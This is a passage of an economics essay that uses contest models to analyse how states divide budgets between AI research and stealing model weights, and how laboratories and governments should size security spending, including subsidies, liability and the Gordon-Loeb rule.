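A thief who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10 percent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65 percent. To keep that chance at 10 percent, the owner would have to reduce p to about 1 percent.

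But attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the thief's method either always works on a given system or never does, and the chance that it works is 10 percent. Ten attempts are then no more likely to succeed than one. A thief who learns from failures, as the laboratory that tried thousands of tricks on Claude apparently did, can do better than the 65 percent that ten independent attempts would give.

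The thief's chance of success also depends heavily on whether the owner notices failed attempts. An owner that doesn't notice them may not know that it is in a contest. If each failure has a 30 percent chance of exposing the thief and ending the campaign, the chance of success over ten attempts drops from 65 to about 27 percent, although no single attempt has become harder. Spending on detection therefore belongs in d even if it blocks nothing by itself.

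The modeller must also decide whether q is the chance of theft in one attempt or over the whole campaign. If T is the thief's budget for a year and q is the chance of theft in that year, compounding q over the year's attempts counts those attempts twice.

The effect of splitting the budget across several attempts depends on m. In the ratio form with m at 1, a thief who splits $20 million evenly into ten independent attempts, each against the full $40 million of protection, raises the chance of at least one success from 33 to 39 percent. With m at 2, the same split cuts the chance from 20 percent to about 2.5 percent.

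### Conclusions that depend on the formula

Under the ratio form, an undefended prize always attracts theft, because the first dollar spent wins it for certain. This is why peace failed in the benchmark model of guns and butter. Hirshleifer shows that peace always fails under this form when both sides move at once. With a draw constant, the thief may leave even an unguarded target alone. In the table's draw form, the thief does so if v is $20 million or less.

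The value of m determines whether protection can deter theft completely. Enough protection can bring theft to zero when m is 1, but when m is below 1, the first dollar spent on theft is so productive that the thief always spends something, whatever the protection. A modeller who picks m = 0.9 for realism therefore rules out complete deterrence by assumption.

Under the logistic form, both sides spend nothing if neither v nor L exceeds 4/k, which is $80 million with the k used in the table. The formula then gives a theft probability of 50 percent, which is absurd for AI theft, so the modeller has to add a constant that lowers the probability at zero spending.

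With higher stakes, the logistic form may have no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning one in which each side settles on a definite amount to spend. At any pair of efforts, another dollar of theft raises q by as much as another dollar of protection lowers it. Both sides could therefore break even on their last dollar only if v and L were equal, and for copied technology they usually aren't. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, one side values the prize at 400 and spends about 66, while the other values it at 100 and spends nothing.

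If the stakes are closer together, at least one side has to randomise. Ewerhart (2021) shows in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* that the equilibrium is unique and works out when each type occurs. In the type he calls insurgency, the stronger side spends a fixed amount while the weaker one switches unpredictably between spending nothing and mounting a large attack. A spreadsheet that looks for one best T and one best d would therefore never settle on an answer.

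Hirshleifer notes that this result may not hold if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, because a steady solution with both sides active can then return. Costs may well rise this way for a state that first cuts its least promising research to pay for hackers. The ratio form can also lack a pure-strategy equilibrium when m is high, which is why many modellers keep m at or below 1.

### A short guide

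| What the model describes | Formula to start with |
|---|---|
| One state trying to steal weights | Asymmetric form with m = 1 and a small s; q is a probability |
| Distillation | Ratio form with m at or below 1 and a ceiling; q is a share |
| A search for software flaws | Count the flaws and calculate q directly |
| Several thieves | A separate q for each, with an explicit assumption about how their attempts are linked |
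| A contest in which the dollar gap matters | Logistic form with a constant, allowing for randomised strategies |

A few checks catch most bad choices of formula. With zero theft effort, q should be zero unless the technology leaks by itself. With zero protection, q should be one only if the thief would really succeed every time. When both budgets double, the change in q, or the lack of one, should be believable. Switching from dollars to yuan must leave q the same, which in the logistic and draw forms means converting k or s as well. If a policy conclusion disappears under another formula that fits the same known cases, it came from the choice of formula.

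## How a trailing state divides its budget between research and theft

Given a formula for q, a modeller can work out how much of a fixed budget the trailing state should put into theft. The best-known answer in conflict economics is the paradox of power, Hirshleifer's finding that the poorer side puts relatively more into fighting and so narrows the gap. Only part of this result applies to AI, because Hirshleifer assumed that the two sides fight over everything they both produce, whereas a state that steals a model gets a copy of it.

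### The paradox of power

In the benchmark model of guns and butter, let the two sides have resources R₁ and R₂ and buy G₁ and G₂ guns. One unit makes either one gun or one unit of butter, and side 1 wins the pot that holds all the butter with probability p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ). Its expected income is therefore:

p₁ × (R₁ + R₂ − G₁ − G₂)

One more gun raises side 1's chance of winning by m × p₁ × p₂ / G₁, where p₂ is the other side's chance. It also shrinks the pot by one unit. That costs side 1 only p₁, because it would have got the missing unit only if it had won. At the best choice, the last gun brings in as much as it costs:

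m × p₁ × p₂ × pot / G₁ = p₁

This simplifies to G₁ = m × p₂ × pot, and the same steps for side 2 give G₂ = m × p₁ × pot. Dividing the first by the second gives G₁/G₂ = p₂/p₁. If side 1 had more guns, G₁/G₂ would be above one and p₂/p₁ below one, which is impossible. So both sides have the same number of guns, and each wins half the time. Setting both probabilities to one half gives the result that Garfinkel and Skaperdas report, which is that each side puts m/(m + 1) times the average resource into guns.

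Suppose one side has 100 units, the other has 60, and m is 1. The average is 80, so each side puts 40 units into guns, which is 40 percent of the richer side's resource and 67 percent of the poorer side's. The richer side makes 60 units of butter and the poorer side 20, so the pot holds 80 and each side can expect 40. If their property had been secure, they would have had 100 and 60. Fighting therefore leaves the richer side 60 units worse off and the poorer side 20, and it eliminates the gap between them.

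Hirshleifer called this complete equalisation the strong form of the paradox. In the weak form, the gap narrows but doesn't close.

The two sides spend the same amount on guns because a gun raises each side's chance of winning the same prize by the same amount, and each gives up the same amount of butter to make it. The richer side turns all of its extra 40 units into butter, which the poorer side has an even chance of winning.

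In this model, the split between production and fighting depends only on ratios. Wittenberg solves a general version in *To Prey or Not to Prey?* and finds that the split doesn't depend on how rich or productive the two sides are overall. Hirshleifer made a similar point in 1991, in a passage Bruner and Oxoby quote in *Appropriation Through Conflict*. If a new tool made researchers in both states twice as productive, the output they compete over would double, but so would the production each side gives up for a unit of fighting, so neither would change its split.

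### When the poorer side can't afford to match

The equal split requires the poorer side to have enough money for its guns. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, its resource must exceed m/(m + 2) times the richer side's, or one third of it when m is 1.

With resources of 100 and 20, the formula gives 30 guns for each side. The poorer side can't make that many, so it turns all 20 units into guns and produces nothing. The richer side's best response is then about 29 guns, which gives expected incomes of 42 for the richer side and 29 for the poorer. The gap has shrunk from 5:1 to about 1.4:1, so only the weak form of the paradox holds.

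The poorer side now earns more than the 20 units it would have had under secure property. When m is 1, insecurity starts to benefit the poorer side at exactly the point where that side stops producing. With resources of 100 and 60, by contrast, both sides lose from insecurity.

Wittenberg also calculates that, as long as both sides produce something, the fighting destroys a fraction m/(m + 1) of what they could have made, however unequal they are. The loss falls once one side gives up production, because that side is too small to do much damage or to have produced much. In the example, the two sides together produce 71 units out of a possible 120, a loss of 41 percent instead of half.

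### The less productive side has more power

So far, both sides have been equally good at making butter. Let β₁ and β₂ be the amounts of butter each makes from one unit of its resource. A gun now costs side 1 β₁ units of butter, so the more productive side gives up more for every gun it buys. The same steps as before lead to:

G₂/G₁ = (β₁/β₂)^(1/(m + 1))

If β₁ is 4, β₂ is 1 and m is 1, the less productive side buys twice as many guns as the other and wins two thirds of the time. This illustrates Skaperdas's result that the side whose resources are worth less in production has more power, meaning a higher chance of winning.

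Side 1 is four times as productive as side 2 but ends up with half its income. If each side has 100 units, side 1 buys about 42 guns and side 2 about 83. Together they produce 250 units of butter, of which side 1 can expect 83 and side 2 can expect 167. Under secure property, they would have had 400 and 100 respectively.

The reasoning behind this applies to AI more readily than the numbers do. If a trailing state's laboratories get little out of an extra dollar, perhaps because they lack chips, it gives up little by spending that dollar on hackers. However, a shortage of chips can also make stolen weights less useful, which reduces the incentive to steal them. The leader does so badly in this model only because both states contest everything it produces, which isn't true when a state's technology is merely copied.

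### How much to spend on stealing a copy

When the trailing state steals a copy, its own research isn't at stake. Its expected payoff is Y + qv − T, where q = θT/(θT + d). Suppose for now that a dollar of research always yields a dollar's worth of results. Another dollar of theft then costs one dollar and raises the expected gain by vθd/(θT + d)². Setting the two equal and solving for T gives the thief's best response:

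T = (√(θvd) − d)/θ

In an invented case, v is $20 billion, d is $4 billion and θ is 1. The thief spends about $4.9 billion, which is the square root of 80 (about 8.9) minus d. The theft succeeds 55 percent of the time, so the thief gains $11.1 billion on average, or $6.1 billion after paying for the theft.

The formula for spending on theft doesn't include the state's budget. States with $5 billion, $10 billion and $20 billion would all spend the same $4.9 billion on theft, which is 99, 49 and 25 percent of their budgets. A state with less than $4.9 billion, such as one with $3 billion, would spend its whole budget on theft.

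The poorer state still puts a larger share of its budget into theft, but only because a fixed sum is a larger share of a small budget. Theft adds $6.1 billion to each of the three states, however far they are behind the leader, so the tendency towards equal incomes disappears. A richer leader attracts more theft only if its technology is also worth more to the thief, whereas in the benchmark model a richer rival means there is more to fight over.

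Skaperdas's result survives the change better. If a dollar of research yields r dollars' worth of results, the best response becomes:

T = (√(θvd/r) − d)/θ

With r at 2, the thief in the example spends only $2.3 billion on theft. With r at 0.5, it spends $8.6 billion if it has that much. Doubling both r and v doesn't change how much it spends on theft.

The budget can also matter through r, because a state that has already funded its best projects gets less out of the next dollar of research and so gives up less by spending it on theft. Suppose x billion dollars of research is worth 4√x billion dollars. The three states then spend about $3.3 billion, $5.3 billion and $7.8 billion on theft. Richer states spend more, but the share of the budget that goes to theft falls from about two thirds for the smallest budget to two fifths for the largest.

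All these figures assume that the thief can use what it steals without doing any research. A state that spent 99 percent of its AI budget on theft would probably have nobody who could run the stolen model.

The thief's spending also depends on protection, and not in a straight line. The table keeps v at $20 billion and θ at 1.

| Protection (d) | Best theft spending (T) | Chance of success (q) | Thief's expected net gain |
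|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | $1.3 billion | 93% | $17.3 billion |
| $1 billion | $3.5 billion | 78% | $12.1 billion |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | 50% | $5 billion |
| $16 billion | $1.9 billion | 11% | $0.2 billion |
| $20 billion | Nothing | 0% | Nothing |

A trailing state doesn't need to spend much to steal from a poorly guarded target. As protection rises, the state first spends more on theft to maintain its chances of success, then less as theft becomes less worthwhile. An owner who sees more attacks after improving its security may therefore still be better protected than before.

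Better hacking tools have a similar effect. With d at $4 billion, theft spending peaks at $5 billion when θ is 0.8. When θ rises to 4, the thief spends only $3.5 billion and succeeds 78 percent of the time.

The thief does best by spending T = v × q × (1 − q). Since q × (1 − q) can't exceed one quarter, the thief never spends more than v/4, regardless of how well the owner protects the technology or how good the thief's tools are. If each dollar of research returns r dollars, the maximum is v/(4r). In the ratio form with m = 2, the maximum doubles from v/4 to v/2.

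### Laboratory tests

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the paradox in 24 experiments with 279 people. Each person in a pair divided an endowment between producing income for the pair and fighting over it. Some people kept the same partner throughout, while others got a new one each round. Their choices fitted the Nash equilibrium far better than they fitted full cooperation, but drifted somewhat towards cooperation, more so with a fixed partner and in the later rounds.

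Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, summarise the two most relevant results. People produced less when the experimenters changed the contest to favour fighting. Under some versions of the contest, the final gap in income was smaller than the initial gap in endowments, as the paradox predicts.

*An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict* (Anderton and Carter, 1997) reports an experiment that is closer to theft because it separates attack from defence. It tested Grossman and Kim's prediction that, as attack becomes more effective against defence, predation should go from none to full and then fall back to partial. A defender first divided an endowment between production and defence. An attacker saw this choice and then divided its own endowment between production and predation. Over eight decision periods, the players moved clearly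 towards the predicted outcomes, mostly in the first few periods. The thief's best response also rises and then falls as θ increases, although the formula holds protection fixed and the experiment let defenders adjust it.

In Duffy and Kim's experiment, people in groups of ten chose in each of 30 rounds to be a producer or a predator. Producers also decided how much of their time to spend on defence. The experimenters set θ at 3.4, for which the theory predicts seven predators and producers who spend 70 percent of their time on defence. In the last ten rounds of the three sessions, producers spent an average of 56 percent of their time on defence, and the number of predators was slightly above seven. In one session defence averaged only 29 percent, and in two rounds all ten people chose predation.

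In three other sessions, an eleventh person set the level of defence for all producers and announced it before the others chose. The theory then predicts 80 percent defence and no predation. In the last ten rounds, defence averaged 79 percent and there were 0.57 predators on average. People earned an average of $34.95, compared with $28.60 in the sessions without this person. All three people in this role sometimes tried lowering defence to 70 percent to see whether the others would keep producing, without much success.

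This experiment shows that people left to themselves tend to spend too little on protection and attract extra predators. A modeller who assumes that laboratories protect themselves optimally may therefore underestimate theft. Everyone in the experiment had the same endowment, so it can't show whether poorer players fight harder.

None of these experiments tests whether the thief's spending is independent of its budget. The nearest evidence is in *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2019), in which groups of three students competed for a prize of 180 tokens over 25 rounds. Each student could spend up to 90, 180 or 540 tokens a round, depending on the version. The theory predicts a bid of 40 tokens in all three versions.

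| Budget per round | Predicted bid | Average bid | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 tokens | 40 | 46 | 52% |
| 180 tokens | 40 | 70 | 39% |
| 540 tokens | 40 | 46 | 8% |

The budget did affect spending, since bids rose by half when it doubled from 90 to 180 tokens. But bids fell back when it tripled to 540, and the share of the budget that people bid fell with each increase. Baik and colleagues suspected that people with a lot of tokens cared less about winning more of them, so they gave another group a budget of 180 and a fixed payment that it couldn't bid. This group bid less than the original 180-token group and about as much as the 540-token group, which supports their explanation. For a modeller, a constant theft budget looks like a reasonable first approximation, but the error could easily reach 50 percent.

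Most of these games also leave out repeated interaction between the same two states. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found that repeated interaction considerably reduced fighting because some groups stopped altogether, though often only after substantial conflict at the start. The static formulas may therefore overstate theft between states that expect to deal with each other for decades.

### When the paradox fails

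The richer side can pull further ahead if the gap is large, but *The Paradox of Power*, by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, states that this happens only when the contest is decisive enough. In the earlier example of 100 units against 20, the final incomes were 42 and 29 with m at 1. With m at 3, the richer side's income is 4.9 times the poorer side's, still just below the initial ratio of five. With m at 4, the incomes are 59 and 8, or about seven to one, so the paradox no longer holds.

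High decisiveness alone doesn't stop the gap from narrowing. With resources of 100 and 60 and a decisiveness m of 4, the poorer side again spends everything on guns, but the gap still narrows, to incomes of 20 and 16.

Wittenberg shows that a more decisive contest makes both sides fight harder when they are evenly matched, but a side that already takes more than about 3.6 times its rival's share shifts resources back to production. In the extreme case, the richer side buys just enough guns to outmatch its rival's 20 and keeps nearly all of the other 80 units.

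The strong form can also fail when production needs both sides' contributions. In the benchmark, the pot is the sum of the two sides' butter. Suppose instead that it is twice the square root of their product, so that neither side's butter is worth anything without the other's. With resources of 100 and 60 and m at 1, the richer side puts 45 percent of its resource into guns and the poorer side 54 percent. Their incomes are about 45 and 32. The poorer side holds back on guns because its butter is scarce, and each unit it moves from butter to guns shrinks the pot more than a unit moved by the richer side would.

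In 1997, the economist Hugh Neary found a case that reverses the paradox. According to Caruso's *A Survey of Theoretical Economic Models of Conflict*, Neary assumed that output is not simply the sum of the inputs and that an unarmed side still keeps a share in the contest. In one type of equilibrium, which Neary called suzerainty, the richer side buys guns and the poorer side only produces, like a colony that pays tribute. When the two sides' combined wealth is very low, neither buys guns. So total wealth can matter when production is more complicated than in Wittenberg's version.

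Risk aversion weakens the paradox in the copying model too. A state that steals weights moves money from fairly safe research to a gamble, and a poor state can least afford to lose. The table compares a risk-neutral state with a cautious one, using the same v of $20 billion, d of $4 billion and θ of 1. The cautious state's utility is the logarithm of its final wealth, so halving its wealth hurts as much as doubling it would help.

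| Budget | Share spent on theft, risk-neutral | Share spent on theft, cautious |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | 100% | 24% |
| $5 billion | 99% | 38% |
| $10 billion | 49% | 35% |
| $20 billion | 25% | 23% |

Among cautious states, the one with $2.5 billion spends a smaller share of its budget on theft than the one with $5 billion, so the paradox that poorer states spend a larger share on theft fails at the bottom of the range. This effect of caution should be weaker for distillation, where the thief usually gets something useful, and could disappear if research is as risky as theft.

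A state isn't a single decision-maker either. Bakshi and Dasgupta's *Internal v. External Rent-seeking with In-group Inequality and Public Good Provision* models two communities whose members fight both the other community and each other, while paying for shared goods at home. As members below the richest class become better off, they gain less from fighting their own rich, who fund most of those goods, and more from fighting outsiders. The better-endowed community can then do better in the contest between the two. Something similar might happen among a trailing state's laboratories, which compete with one another and with foreign ones, but nobody seems to have modelled it.

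### Are theft budgets too small for the theory?

In the benchmark model, two equal sides put half of their resources into fighting when m is 1. No state appears to divide its AI spending that way. States don't publish what they spend on stealing AI technology, but hackers and informants very probably cost far less than the chips, data centres and staff of a national AI industry. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that theft matters little and that a model of the choice between research and theft explains very little.

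This is a good objection to the benchmark, but the copying model can accommodate small theft budgets because the returns to theft are capped. A state can't gain more than v from a stolen model, and it shouldn't spend more than a quarter of v on stealing it. In the earlier illustration of weights stolen on release day, v was $750 million, so the state should spend at most about $188 million. That is less than 2 percent of a $10 billion AI budget, and the percentage will keep falling if AI budgets grow faster than the value of a few months' lead.

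Low spending on theft doesn't show that theft is unimportant or that security is working. In the example with v at $20 billion and d at $4 billion, the first dollar spent on theft returns about five dollars and the last returns one. The state with a $20 billion budget spends a quarter of it on theft, yet theft supplies 42 percent of its expected payoff. As the table of protection levels shows, a thief might spend between one and two billion dollars either because it almost always succeeds or because it almost always fails.

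The reply is limited because the cap applies to each target separately, and a state may steal from several laboratories and do so again after each major release. Five targets worth $750 million each would justify spending up to about $940 million a year, though the figure would be lower if one stolen model made the next less useful. Some of the spending is also hard to recognise. A company that distils a rival's model may book the cost as software subscriptions, and an intelligence service that breaks into a laboratory probably uses people and tools it already had for other work.

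The cap also does little to limit theft spending if v is very large. A government that believed a stolen model would decide a war might value it at hundreds of billions of dollars, and a quarter of that exceeds any plausible theft budget. If such a government still spent little, there would be three possible explanations under the model: protection so weak that theft is cheap, protection so strong that theft isn't worth trying, or a shortage of skilled hackers that money can't quickly fix. A modeller can't tell these apart from the size of the theft budget and needs independent evidence of how often attempts succeed.

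## How much protection to buy

The previous section showed how much the thief would spend at a given level of protection, and the owner can use that result to set its security budget. Research spending stays fixed here, so the owner only has to decide whether another dollar of security prevents more than a dollar of expected loss.

### Weapons and fortifications

Grossman and Kim's 1995 model separates offensive weapons from fortifications. Locked server rooms and background checks count as fortifications, because nobody can use them to break into a foreign laboratory. Grossman and Kim concentrate on what they call a nonaggressive equilibrium, in which nobody buys weapons and all property is fully secure.

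The order of moves helps produce this peaceful equilibrium. In the version that Anderton and Carter tested, the defender moves first and can build just enough protection to make an attack unprofitable. The defender still has to pay for that protection, even though nobody attacks.

Full security is much harder to reach when there are many owners and none of them can influence the number of thieves. In *Predation, Efficiency, and Inequality* (Grossman and Kim, 2002), each person chooses to be either a producer or a predator. If there are R predators per producer and their effectiveness is θ, a producer keeps a share 1/(1 + θR/G) of its output, where G is the ratio of its spending on guards to its spending on production. The producer's best choice is G = √(θR).

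If everyone has the same resources and θ is 0.5, there is one predator for every two producers. Producers spend a third of their resources on guards, keep two thirds of what they make, and end up with 44 percent of what they would have had without predators. Predation never disappears in this model, because if there were fewer predators, producers would cut back on guards until predators ended up with more than producers.

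A leading state that protects a single laboratory is in a stronger position, because its own security determines whether stealing from that laboratory pays.

### The price of stopping theft

With q = θT/(θT + d), the first dollar spent on theft raises the thief's chance of success by θ/d and its expected gain by θv/d. If d is at least θv, that dollar brings in no more than it costs, and later dollars bring in even less. The thief then does best to spend nothing, so the deterrence level is θv.

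Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the technology is worth $4 billion to the thief and that θ is 1. Stopping the theft would then cost $4 billion. If the thief's tools were twice as effective, it would cost $8 billion.

The deterrence level falls if the thief can earn more by spending its money on something else. A trailing state whose own research returns two dollars for every dollar spent gives up twice as much by spending on theft instead, so $2 billion of protection would deter it. Obstacles that nobody built for security also lower the deterrence level, which is θv − s in the formula with a draw constant s.

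Deterrence may still cost more than it is worth to the owner. Below the deterrence level, the thief's best response makes the theft probability:

q = 1 − √(d/(θv))

An owner who moves first therefore faces a total expected cost of:

L × (1 − √(d/(θv))) + d

Another dollar of protection reduces the expected loss by L/(2√(θvd)). Setting this equal to one dollar gives d = L²/(4θv), which leaves a theft probability of 1 − L/(2θv).

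As spending on protection approaches θv, the last dollar saves the owner L/(2θv) dollars. If L is at least 2θv, that dollar saves at least as much as it costs, so the owner should spend θv, which fully deters the thief. The owner should never spend more than θv, because the thief is already spending nothing at that point.

The table compares two owners of the same technology. The laboratory counts only its own loss of $4 billion, while the state also counts the damage to everyone else in the country, for a total of $10 billion.

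| | Laboratory (L = $4 billion) | State (L = $10 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Best spending on protection | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Thief's spending | $1 billion | Nothing |
| Chance of theft | 50% | 0% |
| Expected loss plus protection | $3 billion | $4 billion |

The laboratory values the technology as highly as the thief does, but it still accepts an even chance of losing it. Full deterrence would cost the laboratory $4 billion, as much as it would lose from the theft. Full deterrence is worthwhile only for a defender that would lose at least $8 billion, and the state would lose more than that.

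Some errors in estimating v cost the state little. Suppose the state buys $4 billion of protection, but the technology is worth $5 billion to the thief. The chance of theft is then about 11 percent, and the state's expected total cost is $5.06 billion, compared with $5 billion if it had known the true value. If the technology is worth only $3 billion to the thief, the state has wasted $1 billion. Overestimating the thief's gain can therefore cost more than underestimating it, at least for an owner that cares only about the expected total.

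### When the thief can't see the security

If the thief can't observe protection, or doesn't believe that it will last, both sides effectively choose at the same time. The owner then takes T as given and spends until LθT/(θT + d)² equals one. The thief takes d as given and spends until vθd/(θT + d)² equals one. Dividing one condition by the other gives T/d = v/L, and so:

q = θv/(θv + L)

For the state, q is 4/14, or about 0.29. It spends about $2.0 billion on protection, and the thief spends about $0.8 billion. The state's expected total cost is $4.9 billion, which is $0.9 billion more than when it moves first.

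The laboratory spends $1 billion and faces a 50 percent chance of theft whether or not it moves first, because moving first makes no difference when L equals θv. An owner that moves first gains by committing to more protection than it would otherwise buy if L is larger than θv, and to less if L is smaller, since in that case more protection would prompt the thief to spend more. An owner with a loss of $2 billion would spend $250 million when moving first and about $440 million otherwise.

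A state therefore has more reason than a laboratory to make security visible and hard to undo. It can show how much protection it has without publishing details that would help an attacker. Buildings are a better signal than policies that a manager can quietly drop. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, notes that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while AI models advance in months. The long construction time makes such protection credible once it exists, but it also gives thieves a long period to act before then.

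### Better attack tools can shrink the security budget

An owner spends more on protection as thieves get better tools, but only up to a point. In the table, v stays at $4 billion and each owner moves first.

| Attacker effectiveness (θ) | State's protection | Chance of theft | Laboratory's protection | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $1 billion | 0% | $1 billion | 0% |
| 0.5 | $2 billion | 0% | $2 billion | 0% |
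| 1 | $4 billion | 0% | $1 billion | 50% |
| 1.25 | $5 billion | 0% | $0.8 billion | 60% |
| 2 | $3.1 billion | 38% | $0.5 billion | 75% |
| 5 | $1.25 billion | 75% | $0.2 billion | 90% |

As long as deterrence is worth paying for, spending on protection rises in proportion to θ. It peaks at L/2, when θ equals L/(2v), and then falls because each dollar achieves so little. If both sides move simultaneously, the peak is L/4.

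When θ rises from 0.5 to 1.25, the state more than doubles its protection while the laboratory cuts its own by more than half. If a government sees a laboratory reduce its security budget after attackers have improved, the laboratory may have recognized the threat and decided that resisting is no longer worth the money.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas write that a defender usually has the advantage over an equally armed attacker, which would put θ below 1. Nobody has measured θ for AI laboratories, so a modeller should try values on both sides of the peak.

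### The gap between private and public loss

If the laboratory decides alone, it spends $1 billion and leaves the country with a 50 percent chance of a $10 billion loss. The total expected cost is $6 billion, compared with $4 billion under full deterrence. The laboratory ignores the $6 billion of possible damage to others.

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, gives several reasons why that damage could be large. China could use a stolen internal model to strengthen its military and its hacking, or to speed up its own AI research. It could also distil the model into smaller, cheaper ones that need fewer chips, and so get around US export controls.

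A government can narrow the gap in several ways. The table shows the main ones applied to the example, in billions of dollars, with the cost to the laboratory listed separately from the cost to everyone else.

| Policy | Protection | Chance of theft | Laboratory's expected cost | Everyone else's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| Mandate to spend 4 | 4 | 0% | 4 | 0 |
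| Subsidy of half the cost | 4 | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| Liability, if half of thefts come to light | 3.1 | 13% | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| State help that halves θ | 2 | 0% | 2 | Price of the help |

A mandate makes the laboratory $1 billion worse off and saves everyone else $3 billion. But the regulator needs good estimates of θ and v to set it, and a laboratory can meet a spending target without buying the right protection. Arnold would instead prescribe security measures that are stricter for more dangerous models, with government-audited data centres and security-cleared staff required for the most dangerous.

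Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until safety and security had improved to match. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power because it gives companies an incentive to build safer technology. Unlike an order to spend a fixed sum, such a rule would also give a company a strong reason to look for cheaper protection, because the company couldn't train its next model until its security was good enough.

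A 50 percent subsidy produces the same protection as the mandate but splits the cost between the government and the laboratory. Without a subsidy, the last dollar needed for full deterrence saves the laboratory only 50 cents. If the government pays half, that dollar also costs the laboratory 50 cents, so it is willing to spend enough to deter theft fully. A 25 percent subsidy would raise protection only to about $1.8 billion and leave a 33 percent chance of theft. Arnold describes security spending as a co-investment by the government, which would make a strict regime easier for laboratories to accept. However, laboratories might relabel ordinary computing costs as security.

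Liability makes the laboratory pay for damage to others. In the example, the laboratory need not pay for all of that damage, because a total loss of $8 billion is enough to make full deterrence worthwhile. But a court can act only on a theft that has been discovered. If half of thefts are discovered, the laboratory's expected loss from a theft is $7 billion, and it stops short of full deterrence. A very large judgment could also exceed what a smaller laboratory can pay.

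Amodei wants AI companies to face both liability and regulation. He argues that they should be liable for harms they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He was writing about harm from AI in general, and the principle would be harder to apply to theft, because the thief, rather than the laboratory, does most of the damage.

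State protection can add less than intended if it replaces the laboratory's own. Suppose the laboratory spends $1 billion on security, which is all the protection it wants, and the government provides $3 billion to bring the total to $4 billion. The laboratory then cuts its own spending to zero, so total protection is only $3 billion and the chance of theft is 13 percent. To reach $4 billion, the government has to provide the full amount or require the laboratory to keep spending its $1 billion.

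Help that makes the laboratory's own spending more effective has the opposite result. If classified warnings about an attacker's methods halve θ, the laboratory doubles its spending to $2 billion and theft stops. Most of The Cipher Brief's proposals are of this kind. They include threat briefings from the intelligence services, security guidance from US agencies, a lead agency for the sector and a centre where companies share information about attacks. Most of these would probably cost far less than $3 billion, though nobody has shown that they would come close to halving θ.

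The government can also penalise the thief. When protection is close to the deterrence level, the thief's expected net gain is small. At $3.24 billion of protection, it is only $40 million. An expected penalty of $40 million for any attempt, large or small, would therefore make the thief give up at $3.24 billion instead of $4 billion. With an expected penalty of $100 million, $2.84 billion would be enough. The laboratory would then choose full deterrence without a mandate, because that is less than the $3 billion its best alternative costs. This works only if the penalty is credible, follows even small attempts, and is not one the thief already expects for other reasons.

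### The Gordon-Loeb rule

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed a much simpler guide to security budgets in 2002. In their model, each level of spending gives a fixed chance of a breach, and attackers do not react to the spending. Under their assumptions about how quickly that chance falls as spending rises, the owner should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss it would expect without the spending.

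Suppose the chance of a breach falls exponentially with spending on extra security, d, so that q = q₀e^(−kd), where q₀ is the chance without that spending and k measures how fast spending reduces it. If a breach would cost the owner L, the expected loss without extra security is A = q₀L. The owner's total cost, Ae^(−kd) + d, is lowest when d = ln(kA)/k. As a share of A, this is ln(kA)/(kA), which can't exceed 1/e, or about 37 percent. A laboratory with an even chance of losing $4 billion has an expected loss of $2 billion, so it should spend at most about $740 million.

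The rule gives a maximum, and the best amount may be far below it. If protection works so well that kA is 100, the owner should spend less than 5 percent of its expected loss.

The maximum can also be too low when the thief reacts. In the theft model, an unprotected state with L at $10 billion is certain to lose the technology, so the rule would cap its spending at $3.7 billion. But with θ at 1.25, the best amount to spend is $5 billion. Following the rule would raise the expected total cost only from $5 billion to $5.1 billion, but it would leave a 14 percent chance of theft. A state that wants to avoid a catastrophe may care more about that chance than about the extra $100 million. *The Adversarial Discount* likewise finds that the best investment rises once an attacker can respond.

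Gordon and Loeb's original rule is also based only on the owner's loss. In 2015 they and two colleagues extended it to include damage suffered by others, and found that the best investment for society is larger than the best investment for the owner. A laboratory that applies the original rule correctly can therefore still spend less than is best for the country.

### When defence gives the attacker more to do

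*The Adversarial Discount* replaces the theft model's constant θ with an attacker whose AI both strengthens attacks and weakens the defender's AI. For example, an attacker might train its tools to evade the defender's detection system.

If an attack without AI succeeds half the time against an owner with no AI defences, the model's breach probability can be written in this simplified form:

q = h/(h + 1 + δd)

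Here d is the amount of defensive AI in abstract units, h is the strength of the attack, and δ is how effective each unit of defence is. As the attacker invests more, h rises and δ falls. The fall in δ matters only if d is greater than zero.

The table gives an invented example in which a is the attacker's investment, h = 1 + 0.2 ln(1 + a) and δ = 1/(1 + a). A breach is worth 10 units to the attacker, and each unit of AI costs it 1.

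| Defensive AI | Attacker's best investment | Chance of a breach if the attacker didn't react | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 33% | 39% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 20% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 14% | 20% |
| 8 | 0 | 10% | 10% |

The attacker doesn't invest in AI against an undefended target, because its ordinary methods work well enough. It invests in AI when there are defences to weaken, and stops when they become too strong. More defence still lowers the chance of a breach in every row of the table, but a defender that ignored the attacker's reaction would overestimate how much protection a medium-sized budget buys.

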